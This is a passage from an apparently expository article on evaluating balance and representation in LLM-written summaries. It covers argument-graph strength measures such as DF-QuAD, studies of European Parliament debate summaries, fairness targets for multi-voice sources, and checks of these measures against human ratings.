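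The balance was 0.01 or 0.04 for the defence lawyer's summaries, depending on which model did the labelling, and 0.05 for summaries written for no particular reader. By this measure, the defence lawyer's summaries were, if anything, slightly less favourable to the defence. But three people with Swiss legal training saw a large difference when they read summaries of five criminal cases. They judged all of the summaries OpenAI's o1 wrote for the defence lawyer favourable to the defence, compared with fewer than 20 percent of those it wrote for the prosecutor.

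Five cases is a small sample, and the readers agreed only moderately (kappa 0.47). But the prompt is a likely cause of the discrepancy, because it instructed the model to anticipate and refute the other side's arguments. A fact that a summary mentions only to rebut still counts as included. To detect this, a measure would have to record which statements support or attack which others.

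## Comparing the balance of support and attack

In an argument graph, each node is an argument from the text, and each link means that one argument supports or attacks another. In the shelter passage, the £200,000 saving supports the closure plan, the call to reject the plan attacks it, and the harm to the forty people supports that call.

The links also show which side an argument is on when it never mentions the plan. An argument is con if the path from it to the plan contains an odd number of attacks, and pro if the number is even, including zero. The harm reaches the plan through a support and then an attack, so it counts against the plan. A reply that a nearby hostel had forty free beds would attack the harm, so its path would contain two attacks and it would count in favour of the plan. A graph can therefore show when a summary mentions a fact only to rebut it.

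### The DF-QuAD rule

Researchers have proposed many rules for calculating how strong each argument in a graph is, given the others. *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates* (Rago, Toni and colleagues, 2016) introduced one called DF-QuAD for comparing the options in a decision.

Every argument starts with a base score between 0 and 1. Arguments that nothing supports or attacks keep their base scores, and the rule works from them towards the proposal. At each argument it combines the strengths of the supporters into one force and those of the attackers into another. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) gives the formula in this form:

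force = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) … (1 − sₙ)

The letters s₁ to sₙ stand for the strengths of the arguments on one side, and a side with no arguments has a force of 0. The stronger side then moves the base score towards 1 or 0:

- If support is greater, strength = base + (1 − base) × (support − attack).
- If attack is greater, strength = base − base × (attack − support).

Equal forces leave the base score unchanged.

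In Rago and colleagues' example about ventilating a room, one reason for automatic control is that elderly occupants need simple settings, but three objections attack that reason. If every argument has a base score of 0.5, the objections have a combined force of 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875 and cut the reason's strength from 0.5 to 0.06. The reason then adds almost nothing to the case for automatic control.

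The DF in DF-QuAD stands for "discontinuity-free", because the method removes a jump that an earlier rule allowed. Under that rule, a proposal with very strong attackers and no supporters could have a strength of 0, and adding a single very weak supporter could make its strength jump.

Suppose the council debates the shelter plan, which has a base score of 0.5. Three councillors argue for it and three against, and each of their arguments has a base score of 0.2. Each side has a force of 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488, so the plan stays at 0.5. A summary reports all three arguments in favour but only one against. The attacking force falls to 0.2, and the plan's strength becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.488 − 0.2) = 0.644. Every sentence in the summary is true, so a consistency check would give it a perfect score, but its reader would think the council leaned towards closure.

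With the same base scores, the rule gives these results for the original shelter passage and four of its summaries:

| Text | For the plan | Against the plan | Strength of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | the saving | the call to reject, backed by the harm | 0.42 |
| B: would save £200,000 | the saving | nothing | 0.60 |
| D: author wants the plan rejected because forty people would lose shelter | nothing | the call to reject, backed by the harm | 0.32 |
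| G: although it would put forty people on the street, would save £200,000 | the saving | the harm | 0.50 |
| H: should reject the plan because it would save only £200,000 | nothing | the call to reject, backed by the saving | 0.32 |

In the source, the harm raises the call to reject from 0.2 to 0.36, enough to outweigh the saving and bring the plan below 0.5. The plan does not fall below 0.5 in B or G, so the comparison detects the slanted summary G, which passed the consistency check and scored higher than D on coverage by argument role. However, it detects only G's missing conclusion, not its emphasis, because swapping the two halves of the sentence around "although" would change the emphasis without changing the graph.

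D and H have the same strength because their graphs have the same shape. To tell them apart, a measure would have to match individual arguments and check whether the saving is on the same side in both texts.

### Five measures for parliamentary debates

Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026) applied these ideas to the European Parliament in *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*. Members debate a resolution made up of numbered provisions, such as a recommendation to extend the mandate of the EU's disease control agency to non-communicable diseases. The researchers call each provision a proposal and give it a base score of 0.5. They call each argument from the debate a speech argument and give it a base score of 0.2, which they chose because it gave reasonable results in early trials.

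They built one graph from the debate and another from its summary, then calculated five measures:

1. Relevance is the share of speech arguments with a path to at least one provision.
2. The pro-con ratio is the number of pro arguments for a provision divided by the number of all arguments that bear on it.
3. Acceptance consistency is the share of provisions with the same status, accepted or not, in both graphs. A provision is accepted if it belongs to a set of arguments that do not attack one another and that together answer every attack from outside.
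4. Balance consistency is the share of provisions whose strength is on the same side of 0.5 in both graphs.
5. Strength accuracy is the share of provisions whose strength in the summary is within 0.1 of their strength in the debate.

The first two describe a single graph, so a user has to compare the values for the debate and the summary. The other three compare the graphs directly. All five leave out who made each argument, so they cannot show whether each speaker got a fair share of the summary.

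The dataset contains 511 arguments from three debates held between 2006 and 2008. A language model, Claude Haiku, labelled pairs of arguments as support, attack or no relation. In the debate graphs, an argument could support or attack only a provision or an earlier argument, which rules out circular chains. A summary may not follow the order of the debate, so its graph could contain them.

### Results for two debates

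Claude Sonnet and the smaller Claude Haiku each summarised the debates. The prompt asked for a comprehensive summary and did not mention balance. The paper reports these scores for two of the debates:

| Measure | Debate 1: Sonnet | Debate 1: Haiku | Debate 2: Sonnet | Debate 2: Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Sentence entailment | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
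| Relevance | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Pro-con ratio (debates: 0.53 and 0.50) | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Acceptance consistency | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Balance consistency | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Strength accuracy | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

BERTScore hardly varied, while balance consistency ranged from 0.19 to 0.53. On the first debate, the Haiku summary scored higher on entailment but worse on both balance and strength accuracy.

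The differences between the two summarisers are small in absolute terms. The published shares are consistent with totals of 27 provisions in the first debate and 15 in the second. If those counts are right, Sonnet's lead in balance consistency is two provisions in one debate and one in the other. The gap in strength accuracy is larger, six provisions in each debate.

As Cunningham and colleagues point out, the perfect scores for acceptance consistency are meaningless because no provision was accepted in any graph. A single unanswered attack on a provision or on one of its supporters is enough to rule the provision out. Even provision 10, which had a strength of 1.00 in the Haiku summary of the second debate, was not accepted.

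Both summaries made the provisions look better supported than they were in the debate. For the seven provisions the paper lists from the second debate, strengths range from 0.47 to 0.60 in the debate, 0.52 to 0.90 in the Sonnet summary and 0.82 to 1.00 in the Haiku summary. Neither summary lowered the strength of any provision.

Provision 15 calls on the EU and its member states to continue the Better Regulation programme. Its strength was 0.47 in the debate, which is slight net opposition, and 0.89 in the Haiku summary. The summary's graph contains three arguments that directly support the provision and one that attacks it, as in the council example above.

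Those four direct links would give only 0.644 if each argument had kept its base score. For the result to be 0.89, the supporters must have gained strength from other sentences in the summary. If the supporters were equally strong, each had a strength of at least 0.40, or 0.73 if the attacker stayed at 0.2.

The Sonnet summary kept more of the opposition, with six attackers and five supporters. Their base scores alone would give the provision a strength of 0.47, the same as in the debate. The published strength is 0.54, so links among the summary's sentences moved the provision from slight opposition to slight support. Sonnet therefore failed the balance consistency test on this provision, as Haiku did, although Sonnet's list of arguments gives a much fuller account of the disagreement.

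Cunningham and colleagues did not ask readers which summaries seemed fairer. They present the study as a proof of concept and suggest user studies as a next step.

### Small shifts and long debates

Balance consistency treats 0.5 as a sharp boundary, and many of the provisions were almost exactly on it. Four of the seven listed provisions had a strength of 0.50 in the debate, rounded to two decimal places. One of these had a strength of 0.52 in the Sonnet summary, so whether it passes depends on the third decimal place of its strength in the debate.

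The measure can also miss a large change if both values are above 0.5. The balance for Provision 10 rose from 0.53 to 1.00 in the Haiku summary, which turned an almost even debate into unanimous support, yet it passes. Strength accuracy catches this case, so it makes sense to read the two measures together.

Strength accuracy has a different weakness because strength depends on the number of arguments as well as their balance. The next table assumes that every argument links directly to the proposal and has a strength of 0.2. It also shows quadratic energy, another common rule, which uses the difference between the total strengths on each side.

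| Supporters | Attackers | Pro-con ratio | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| 40 | 20 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.97 |

In every row, supporters outnumber attackers two to one. Under DF-QuAD, this majority has almost no effect in a long debate, because support and attack both approach their maximum of 1 and cancel out. A summary that reduced 40 supporters and 20 attackers to four and two would keep the proportions but raise the proposal's strength from 0.506 to 0.615. That exceeds the tolerance of 0.1, so the proposal would fail. Quadratic energy has the opposite problem, since it makes the same majority look overwhelming in a long debate and slight in a short summary.

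Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026), in *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework*, criticise DF-QuAD for an extreme form of this behaviour. If a proposal has a supporter and an attacker that both have strength 1, it keeps its base score however many others there are on either side. *Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026) describes the same property more formally. DF-QuAD satisfies monotonicity, so an extra attacker never makes a proposal stronger, but not strict monotonicity, so the extra attacker may make no difference.

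A strength of 0.5 can therefore mean that nobody discussed a provision, that the two sides were equal, or that both had so many arguments that the difference vanished. Cunningham and colleagues interpret values near 0.5 as a sign that a provision was contested. The average pro-con ratios for the two debates, 0.53 and 0.50, support this interpretation, but the paper does not give the ratio for each provision.

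The ratio barely changed in the Sonnet summaries, from 0.53 to 0.52 for the first debate and from 0.50 to 0.52 for the second, although several strengths in the second debate rose sharply. In the Haiku summary of the second debate, the ratio rose from 0.50 to 0.65. Both measures therefore indicate that Haiku tilted that debate towards support, whereas the only evidence against Sonnet is the rise in strengths, which may be partly due to the shorter text.

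Strength accuracy also depends on the choice of base score. When Cunningham and colleagues raised the base score for speech arguments from 0.15 to 0.2 and then 0.25, strength accuracy for Sonnet's summary of the first debate rose from 0.37 to 0.52 and then 0.59. Sonnet scored higher than Haiku at all three settings, so the ranking of the two models is more stable than their scores.

Different rules can also give very different strengths for the same graph. Alfano and colleagues apply four rules to a claim with a base score of 0.5, one attacker of 0.9 and two supporters of 0.1 and 0.2. They report strengths of 0.62, 0.41, 0.19 and 0.37, with DF-QuAD the lowest. The 0.62 appears to be a mistake, because the formula they give for that rule produces 0.35. With 0.35 instead, all four rules put the claim below 0.5, but the strengths still range from 0.19 to 0.41. Comparing which side of 0.5 claims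 fall on may therefore be more robust to the choice of rule than comparing their exact strengths.

Circular chains also complicate the calculation, though only for the summaries. If two arguments affect each other, the rule must be applied repeatedly until their strengths settle. Cunningham and colleagues stopped once the values were changing by less than 0.001. They do not report how many graphs contained circular chains.

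A random baseline would help separate the effect of shortening from the effect of the summariser's choices. Researchers could draw random sets of arguments from the debate, each as large as the set in the summary, and calculate the same measures. In the council debate, there are 15 ways to keep four of the six arguments. Nine keep two on each side, and six keep three on one side and one on the other, so a summariser that chose at random would produce an unbalanced summary 40 percent of the time without favouring either side. A balance consistency of 0.26 or 0.53 is hard to interpret without this baseline for the real debates.

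### How far to trust the links

All these calculations assume that the links are correct, and people often disagree about them. Three coders with expertise in EU politics labelled 481 pairs of arguments from the parliamentary debates, with two coders labelling each pair and the third settling any disagreement. They agreed on 76.6 percent of pairs overall, and kappa ranged from 0.30 to 0.54.

Taken together, these figures imply that the coders would have agreed by chance on roughly half to two-thirds of the pairs. That can happen only if one label, presumably "no relation", is very common. Always choosing that label would be right at least that often, which is the standard to keep in mind for the models:

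| Model | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on eight other datasets | 0.21 | 0.27 |

Cunningham and colleagues used Haiku to build the graphs because it was cheaper than Sonnet. In a short summary, one wrong label can change the strength substantially. Suppose a summary has three supporters and three attackers, giving a true strength of 0.5. If the model misses one attack, the strength rises to 0.56. If it labels an attack as support, the strength rises to 0.62. Only the second error changes the strength by more than the tolerance.

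Haiku also wrote half of the summaries, and Sonnet, which comes from the same company, wrote the rest. A model may find links more easily in prose like its own than in politicians' speeches. Repeating the analysis with a model from another company would show how much this affects the results.

The Better Regulation example contains several doubtful links. Haiku was instructed to choose "no relation" when two arguments address different topics or aspects without directly supporting or contradicting each other. But one of the supposed attacks on the provision is Godfrey Bloom's argument that state aid is a form of taxation and that politicians nearly always waste money, which has no obvious bearing on whether to continue a programme for better regulation. One of the supporting arguments in the Haiku summary is a sentence about what "the consensus seemed to be", which is the summariser's own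 generalisation, not an argument a speaker made. The graph counts it like any other argument because none of the five measures checks whether the summary's arguments occurred in the debate.

The paper's supplement defines measures that would do this. Precision and recall compare the speech arguments in the debate with those in the summary. A third measure checks whether each shared argument stayed on the same side, which would detect summary H. All three need a reliable way to match arguments across the texts, which the researchers leave to future work.

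### Argument mining on unfamiliar text

Llama 3.1's poor result, below the 33 percent expected from random guessing among three labels, fits a wider pattern. In *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining*, Feger, Boland and Dietze (2025) trained four small language models to recognise argumentative sentences, using 17 datasets that ranged from student essays to presidential debates. When they tested a model on the dataset it had learned from, the best F1 averaged 0.79. On a different dataset, 97 percent of the results were below that average and 62 percent were below 0.65.

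They then removed punctuation and function words, such as "because" and "against". This deleted about half the words in each sentence, including most of those that signal an argument. For example, "They should increase more routes to make people transport more easily" became "increase routes people transport easily". In the tests across datasets, three of the models lost at most 0.02 in average F1. These models had evidently learned which topics go with the label "argument" in a given dataset and little about how people argue. The fourth model, which had extra training on the structure of arguments, did somewhat better on new datasets but lost more (0.05) without the function words, which suggests that it had relied on them.

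These were small models, and their task was to find arguments, not to link them. Large language models that work from instructions do not need training on a particular dataset. Cunningham and colleagues chose them partly because Gorur, Rago and Toni (2025) had used them to identify support and attack. The accuracy table supports that choice, since all the models working from instructions did far better than the trained one.

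Even so, their accuracy varies a lot with the task. In *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 correctly classified 91.9 percent of arguments from debate websites as for or against a thesis. It was right in 78.0 percent of cases on another dataset, which also included sentences that were not arguments. The models were sensitive to the wording of the prompt and tended to miss implicit criticism, which is common in parliaments. *GRASP* (2026) reports a good result for explicit criticism. Six models rated how strongly arguments attacked each other, and counterpoints that people wrote to answer a particular point averaged 0.756, much higher than other arguments rated against the same point.

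Building a whole graph is harder, because the model must also decide which of many possible pairs are linked. Even when people had already marked the arguments in medical abstracts, *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* reports an F1 of only 51.5 out of 100 for finding links and 46.2 for also getting their type right. Both scores were well above the previous best. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) combines 33 datasets. On its mining tasks, DeepSeek-R1-32b, an older open model, averaged an F1 of only 35 out of 100 when given instructions but no examples. That average includes some tasks that require the exact boundaries of each argument.

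Since models tend to miss implicit criticism, the graphs will probably lack some attacks, which could make a fair summary look biased. Suppose a debate has 40 arguments on each side, its summary has four on each side, and the labeller misses half the attacks in both texts. The proposal's strength should be 0.5 in both, but according to the earlier table it would be 0.51 in the debate and 0.62 in the summary, because a lost attack matters more when there are few arguments. This could explain some of the apparent shift towards support in the parliamentary summaries. Checking the labeller's errors on attacks and supports separately, in both debates and summaries, would help to show whether it does.

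Having a second model review the graphs is only a partial safeguard. Bąba (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, planted structural faults, such as circular support, in human-made graphs. A model reviewer found nearly all of them, but it also flagged almost one in ten correct graphs as faulty and sometimes gave different results for the same graph. Ordinary software can find such faults exactly and much faster. Neither check can establish that a speech attacks a given provision, so someone who knows the subject still has to read at least a sample of the links. The lists of supporters and attackers make that practical for a single provision, as in the Better Regulation example.

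## Sources with many voices

The shelter passage has one author, so a summary either keeps the author's position or loses it. If the council held a public consultation on the closure plan, it might receive a hundred comments that disagree, and no single stance label would describe them. A measure would then have to compare the distribution of positions in the comments with the distribution in the summary.

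### Three targets

An early argument for fair summaries of this kind concerned tweets. According to *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content* (2018), different social groups wrote tweets of similar quality, so each group deserved a chance to appear in the summary, where a tweet gets far more exposure than elsewhere. But "fair" can mean at least three things:

- Proportional shares: each position takes up the same share of the summary as of the source.
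- Equal space: each side gets the same amount of space, however many people are on it.
- Minimum mention: every position appears at least once.

*Fairness for Whom?* (2021) defines the first two for social groups. *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives* (2023) gives similar definitions and also lets users choose their own target distribution.

Suppose 70 of the 100 comments are for the closure plan, 20 are against it and 10 are undecided. Here are four possible ten-sentence summaries, in which each sentence reports one position. A summary counts as proportional if changing at most one sentence would make its shares match those of the comments exactly. It gives equal space if "for" and "against" get the same number of sentences.

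| Summary | For | Against | Undecided | Proportional | Equal space | Minimum mention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 7 | 2 | 1 | pass | fail | pass |
| K | 8 | 2 | 0 | pass | fail | fail |
| L | 5 | 5 | 0 | fail | pass | fail |
| M | 4 | 4 | 2 | fail | pass | pass |

No ten-sentence summary could pass all three tests. Shorter summaries make the choice harder. With four sentences, the split closest to the true shares is three for, one against and none undecided, so the most proportional summary leaves out the ten undecided people.

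A literal minimum-mention rule would also give a sentence to a position that only one person holds. Voting theory has a more practical version called justified representation, which guarantees a place only to opinions with enough support. In the standard definition, a group is large enough if its size is at least the number of participants divided by the number of places. The ten undecided residents therefore qualify in a ten-sentence summary but not in a four-sentence one, where a group needs 25 people. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) points out that this guarantee can be weak. If two very popular opinions are enough to satisfy it, the other five places in a selection of seven can go to any opinions.

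Another method from voting theory identifies the individual comments that a summary neglects. *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2026) treats comments as voters and gives each a budget that reflects how well the selected statements represent it. In a test on a lopsided summary, comments on the neglected topic had budgets averaging 0.12, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the two overrepresented topics.

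The space a summary gives each position is an imperfect measure of what a reader learns about how common each position is. For example, "Seven in ten comments support the plan, two in ten oppose it and one in ten are undecided" gives the three positions about the same number of words but tells the reader the exact split. A measure should record both the shares a summary states and the space it gives each position.

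### Balanced news in, unbalanced summaries out

If the source has equal numbers of left, centre and right articles, the proportional and equal targets are the same. *When Bigger Isn't Better*, the April 2026 study that found too little centrist content in summaries of several articles, used such sets. Centrist content made up 4.1 to 22.3 percent of the summaries, depending on the model, compared with 33 percent in an even split. Whether the rest leaned left or right also varied by model. Summaries by Gemma-3 27B were 65.6 percent right and 25.1 percent left, while those by Qwen2.5 1.5B were 39.4 percent right and 54.1 percent left.

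The shortage of centrist content may come partly from the measurement, because the articles' labels are AllSides ratings but the summaries' labels come from a classifier. If the classifier rarely assigns the label "centre", even a summary that copied equally from all three articles would seem to lack centrist content. The classifier is a weaker explanation for the differences between models, because it labelled all of their summaries.

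### Matching a known distribution of opinion

A system that answers "What do guests think about the pool?" usually retrieves a few reviews and writes its answer from those. Choosing the wrong reviews can skew the answer before any writing begins. Thakur, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, tried to prevent this by selecting reviews whose opinions match the distribution in the whole collection. They placed each review on a seven-step scale from -30 (strongly negative) to +30 (strongly positive) and compared the distributions using the Wasserstein distance:

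distance = step size × Σ |source share up to this level − selection share up to this level|

The sum runs over every level except the highest. This measure reflects the order of positions, as stance distance does for single texts. For the consultation, the levels could be "against", "undecided" and "for", with a step size of 1. A summary that moves 20 percentage points from "for" to "undecided" has a distance of 0.2 from the comments. Moving the same 20 points to "against" gives 0.4.

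On hotel reviews, the method reduced the distance from 13.60 for ordinary retrieval to 2.76. On car reviews it fell from 13.33 to 4.14, and on a forum for online sellers, a variant of the method reduced it from 10.33 to 5.86. These figures describe only the retrieved reviews. Five model judges separately compared pairs of answers, with each answer based on five reviews. Across 156 questions, the answers from the hotel-review method won 51 comparisons against ordinary retrieval, lost 8 and tied 97. The paper's reported win rate of 86 percent is correct for decided comparisons but leaves out the ties.

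The judges then repeated the comparison under two definitions of fairness. Under the first, they were given the true distribution of views and told to penalise answers that exaggerated a small minority. Under the second, they were told to reward answers for including rare views, even if those views got too much space. The new method beat ordinary retrieval in 34 percent of comparisons under the first definition and 38 percent under the second. A rival method that seeks variety beat ordinary retrieval in 26 and 35 percent. Most of the new method's lead over its rival therefore depended on defining fairness as proportional representation.

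The "known" distribution also covers only people who wrote reviews, and Thakur and colleagues acknowledge that people with strong feelings are more likely to write one. Similarly, 70 percent of comments in the consultation may not mean 70 percent of residents, so a summary should refer to "respondents" or "comments".

### Merging opinions before writing

A model can also lose the disagreement while it writes. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, January 2026) separated merging opinions from writing the summary. One model extracted each film critic's verdict on seven aspects, such as plot, script and pacing. An algorithm then found the combination of verdicts that disagreed least with the critics, and averaged the results if there was a tie. Finally, a language model turned the merged verdicts into prose.

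The researchers compared this with Fusion-of-N, a method in which the model combines all the reviews as it writes. GPT-4.1 scored the summaries from 1 to 10 on criteria including whether they kept the contrast between critics and accurately conveyed how common each opinion was.

| Model | Contrast: Fusion-of-N | Contrast: merged first | Prevalence: Fusion-of-N | Prevalence: merged first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
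| LLaMA 3B | 1.18 | 6.42 | 1.31 | 6.62 |
| LLaMA 8B | 3.25 | 6.79 | 3.52 | 6.96 |
| Qwen3 14B | 6.36 | 6.71 | 6.67 | 6.93 |
| GPT-5 | 6.66 | 5.13 | 6.83 | 6.23 |

Merging first improved the weakest models' summaries but made GPT-5's worse on both criteria, so today's leading models may not benefit. The researchers saw the same pattern when they inspected summaries of 50 films. This is weak confirmation, because they did the inspection themselves and chose films on which the scores had clearly diverged.

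Minimising disagreement does not necessarily protect minority views. If the algorithm minimises total disagreement, its verdict on the closure plan is "for", and the other 30 comments are lost. If it minimises the largest disagreement, the verdict is "mixed", but it would also be "mixed" if 99 people supported the plan and one opposed it. Neither verdict shows what share of people held each view. Those shares can be counted from the individual verdicts extracted in the first step, which would therefore be a better basis for measuring a summary than the merged verdict.

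### Which speakers parliamentary summaries drop

In a parliamentary debate, it also matters who said what. The argument graphs in the previous section leave this out, but an earlier study by the same lead researchers measured it directly. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) had five models summarise 50 European Parliament debates containing 1,242 speeches. Another model, Qwen3 30B, then tried to reconstruct each speaker's issues, position, arguments and proposals from the summary alone. The researchers used BERTScore to compare each reconstruction with the original speech. If a summary omits a speaker, there is nothing to reconstruct, so that speaker's score is near 0.

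They illustrate the method with a debate in which John supports spending more on doughnuts and Paul opposes it. Scoring the whole summary at once gives 0.72 if the summary swaps their positions and 0.62 if it paraphrases them, although the swap should score lower. Scoring speaker by speaker corrects the order, with 0.50 for the swap and 0.56 for the paraphrase. But the gap is small, so a low score could still reflect only a change of wording.

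Three experts checked the reconstructions for 30 speakers and judged 96 percent of them accurate. This supports the reconstruction step, but it doesn't test whether BERTScore detects a changed position in a real speech.

Most of the models neglected speakers in the middle or later parts of the debate. The next table gives the predicted score for three speakers, calculated from the study's regression coefficients. In the two-stage method, the model first summarises each speech, then combines the positions, issues, arguments and proposals separately before writing the final summary.

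| Speaker | GPT-5, direct | Claude Sonnet 4, direct | Claude Sonnet 4, two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Two-thirds of the way through | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Last | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

Speakers who come two-thirds of the way through a source are among the least well represented in Claude Sonnet 4's summaries. The two-stage method represents later speakers better, partly by representing the first less well. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention had no significant effect on the order bias. Two small models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, left many speakers in the middle out of their summaries altogether.

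Party and language mattered less than speaking order. In the Claude summaries, speakers from left-of-centre parties fared better, mainly because the summaries omitted less of what they said, rather than because they misrepresented it less. Phi-4 showed a similar difference, but only with the new method, because its direct summaries left out too many speakers to compare parties.

The Claude models also represented speeches in languages other than English less accurately, even when they summarised the official English translations. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the translations had already lost information. The scoring could also be responsible, because it compares an English reconstruction with a speech in its original language, and they note that the software used for this comparison is weaker in less common languages.

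### Asking participants whether a summary represents them

In all the measures so far, someone else decides what a contributor meant. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge for themselves. They chose ten questions, five with two sides (such as whether the government should accept more refugees) and five open-ended (such as how to improve tipping). For each question, 300 people in the United States wrote an opinion, and five models summarised samples of the opinions.

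The researchers then recruited 4,500 other people, six for each of the 750 summaries. Each wrote an opinion on the question before reading the summary, then rated the summary from 1 to 5 on four points:

- how well it reflected their own perspective (representativeness)
- how informative it was
- how neutral it was
- whether they would approve of policymakers using it

They also compared it with a second summary on the same points.

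Zhu and colleagues used 3,600 of these judgments to train DeliberationJudge, a small model that takes a question, one person's opinion and a summary, and predicts that person's four ratings. On the other 900 judgments, the Spearman correlation between its predictions and people's ratings was 0.47 for representativeness and 0.38 to 0.49 for the other three ratings. GPT-5, given five examples, reached 0.37 for representativeness and at most 0.27 for the others.

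DeliberationJudge transfers poorly to new subjects. On questions about phones in schools and flexible work, its correlations fell to between 0.05 and 0.23. A council would therefore need new human ratings before using it for a consultation on a night shelter. Its ranking of the five summarising models by representativeness correlated at 0.60 with the human ranking, but with only five models, a random ranking would do at least as well about one time in six.

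The researchers used DeliberationJudge to compare 18 models, this time checking each summary against the opinions it summarized. Average scores across the four points ranged from 0.550 to 0.622 out of 1, or about 3.4 to 4.0 on the original scale. Scores improved as the number of opinions rose from 10 to about 100, then levelled off.

To study minority opinions, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, tariffs and how AI has changed people's lives. People who thought most Americans disagreed with them got lower representativeness scores, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. The researchers also used software to find opinions with unusual content. Across all ten original questions, these scored 0.036 lower on average than other opinions, compared with a gap of 0.001 for randomly chosen ones. The 0.036 gap is small, about 0.3 points on the five-point scale,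 but it appeared with every model.

Neither group is a minority in the way the 20 residents who oppose the closure plan are. On tariffs, the software searched for unusual reasoning within each stance, so an outlier could hold the most common stance. One respondent welcomed tariffs because they restart conversations about race. The result is good evidence that summaries underrepresent unusual reasons, but weaker evidence that they underrepresent the less popular side. Nobody has checked whether DeliberationJudge is as accurate for unusual opinions as for common ones.

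According to the study's abstract, the order of the comments can bias summaries, but its test found no consistent effect. When two models summarised 500 and 1,000 comments, representativeness did not rise or fall steadily with a comment's position. *When Bigger Isn't Better* also found no significant effect of article order on its measures. These results are compatible with the strong effect in parliamentary debates. If a summary ignores a comment in the middle of a long list, a similar comment elsewhere may still get the same view included, but a member of parliament whom the summary doesn't name gets no credit when a colleague makes the same point.

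### What participants know and what they can't see

A participant knows which part of their comment mattered most to them. Someone who opposes closing a shelter because their brother sleeps there may feel misrepresented by a summary that says opponents worry about "community impact", while an outside rater might accept it as a paraphrase. Ratings from many participants also show who feels left out.

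Even when a model reads the person's written opinion, it predicts their rating only moderately well. Participants may be using knowledge that they didn't write down, or their ratings may be noisy. The study can't distinguish these explanations, because each combination of opinion and summary has only one human rating. Asking some people to rate the same summary again a week later would help measure the noise.

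Participants are less able to judge whether the whole summary is balanced, because they haven't read the other comments. A resident can tell that a summary includes their objection, but not whether two people raised it or twenty. People are also poor judges of whether their own opinions are unusual. In the deliberation study, the people who felt they were in the minority and the people with unusual opinions overlapped by less than 10 percent. On tariffs, judging by the published figures, about 18 people in 1,000 seem to have belonged to both groups, compared with about 12 expected by chance.

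A rater may score a summary low because their view was never in the source, rather than because the summariser dropped it. The 4,500 raters had not contributed opinions to the summaries they read, some of which drew on as few as ten opinions. To measure omission, researchers need ratings from the people whose comments the model received.

An average rating can also hide the fact that a summary leaves some people's views out. If a summary of the consultation reports only support for the plan, the 70 supporters might rate it 5 and the other 30 people might rate it 1, for an average of 3.8. A summary that 60 people rate 4 and 40 rate 3 averages 3.6, although nobody feels excluded. The council should therefore look at the ratings separately for each position, and have someone who has read all the comments check the proportions.

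## Testing the measures against human readers

A measure of stance, framing or values should be both reliable and valid. It is reliable if repeating it on the same texts gives the same result, and valid if that result matches what readers take the source and the summary to say. A labeller that marks every text as neutral is perfectly reliable but not valid.

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found a milder version of this problem among 21 model judges. They asked the judges which of two chatbot answers was better, then repeated the question and swapped the order of the answers. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge, scoring 0.992 out of 1. But it picked the answer in one position about 69 percent of the time, when swapping the order should have made this 50 percent.

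They also warn that raw agreement overstates how well a judge matches people, and report that 85 percent agreement on one benchmark corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48. Chance agreement explains only part of that gap. The benchmark has three labels, and if all three were equally common, 85 percent agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. Agreement figures are comparable only if they cover the same items, and here the 85 percent leaves out the pairs that people had called a tie, while the kappa apparently includes them.

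### The PoliSum ratings

*Summarization of Opinionated Political Documents with Varied Perspectives* (Deas and McKeown, 2024) contains the most direct test of stance measures on summaries. Its dataset, PoliSum, comes from The Flip Side, a website that collects passages from opinion articles about American political controversies and sums up each side in a sentence. The dataset has 907 topics with about ten passages each. A model receives the left and right passages mixed together and has to write a one-sentence summary of each side.

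Six political science students rated summaries for 40 left and 40 right perspectives. For each perspective they saw four versions: the website's own summary and those of Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x22B and GPT-4o. Two students compared each version with the passages and rated it from 1 (no match) to 4 (complete match) on five points:

- Stance: whether it has the same attitude as most of the passages.
- Object: whether it identifies what the passages take a position on.
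- Intensity: whether it expresses the position as strongly as they do.
- Consensus: whether it conveys how far the passages agree with one another.
- Reasoning: whether the passages support the reasons it gives.

| Summary | Stance | Object | Intensity | Consensus | Reasoning | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website | 2.9 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 20 |
| Mistral | 2.4 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 49 |
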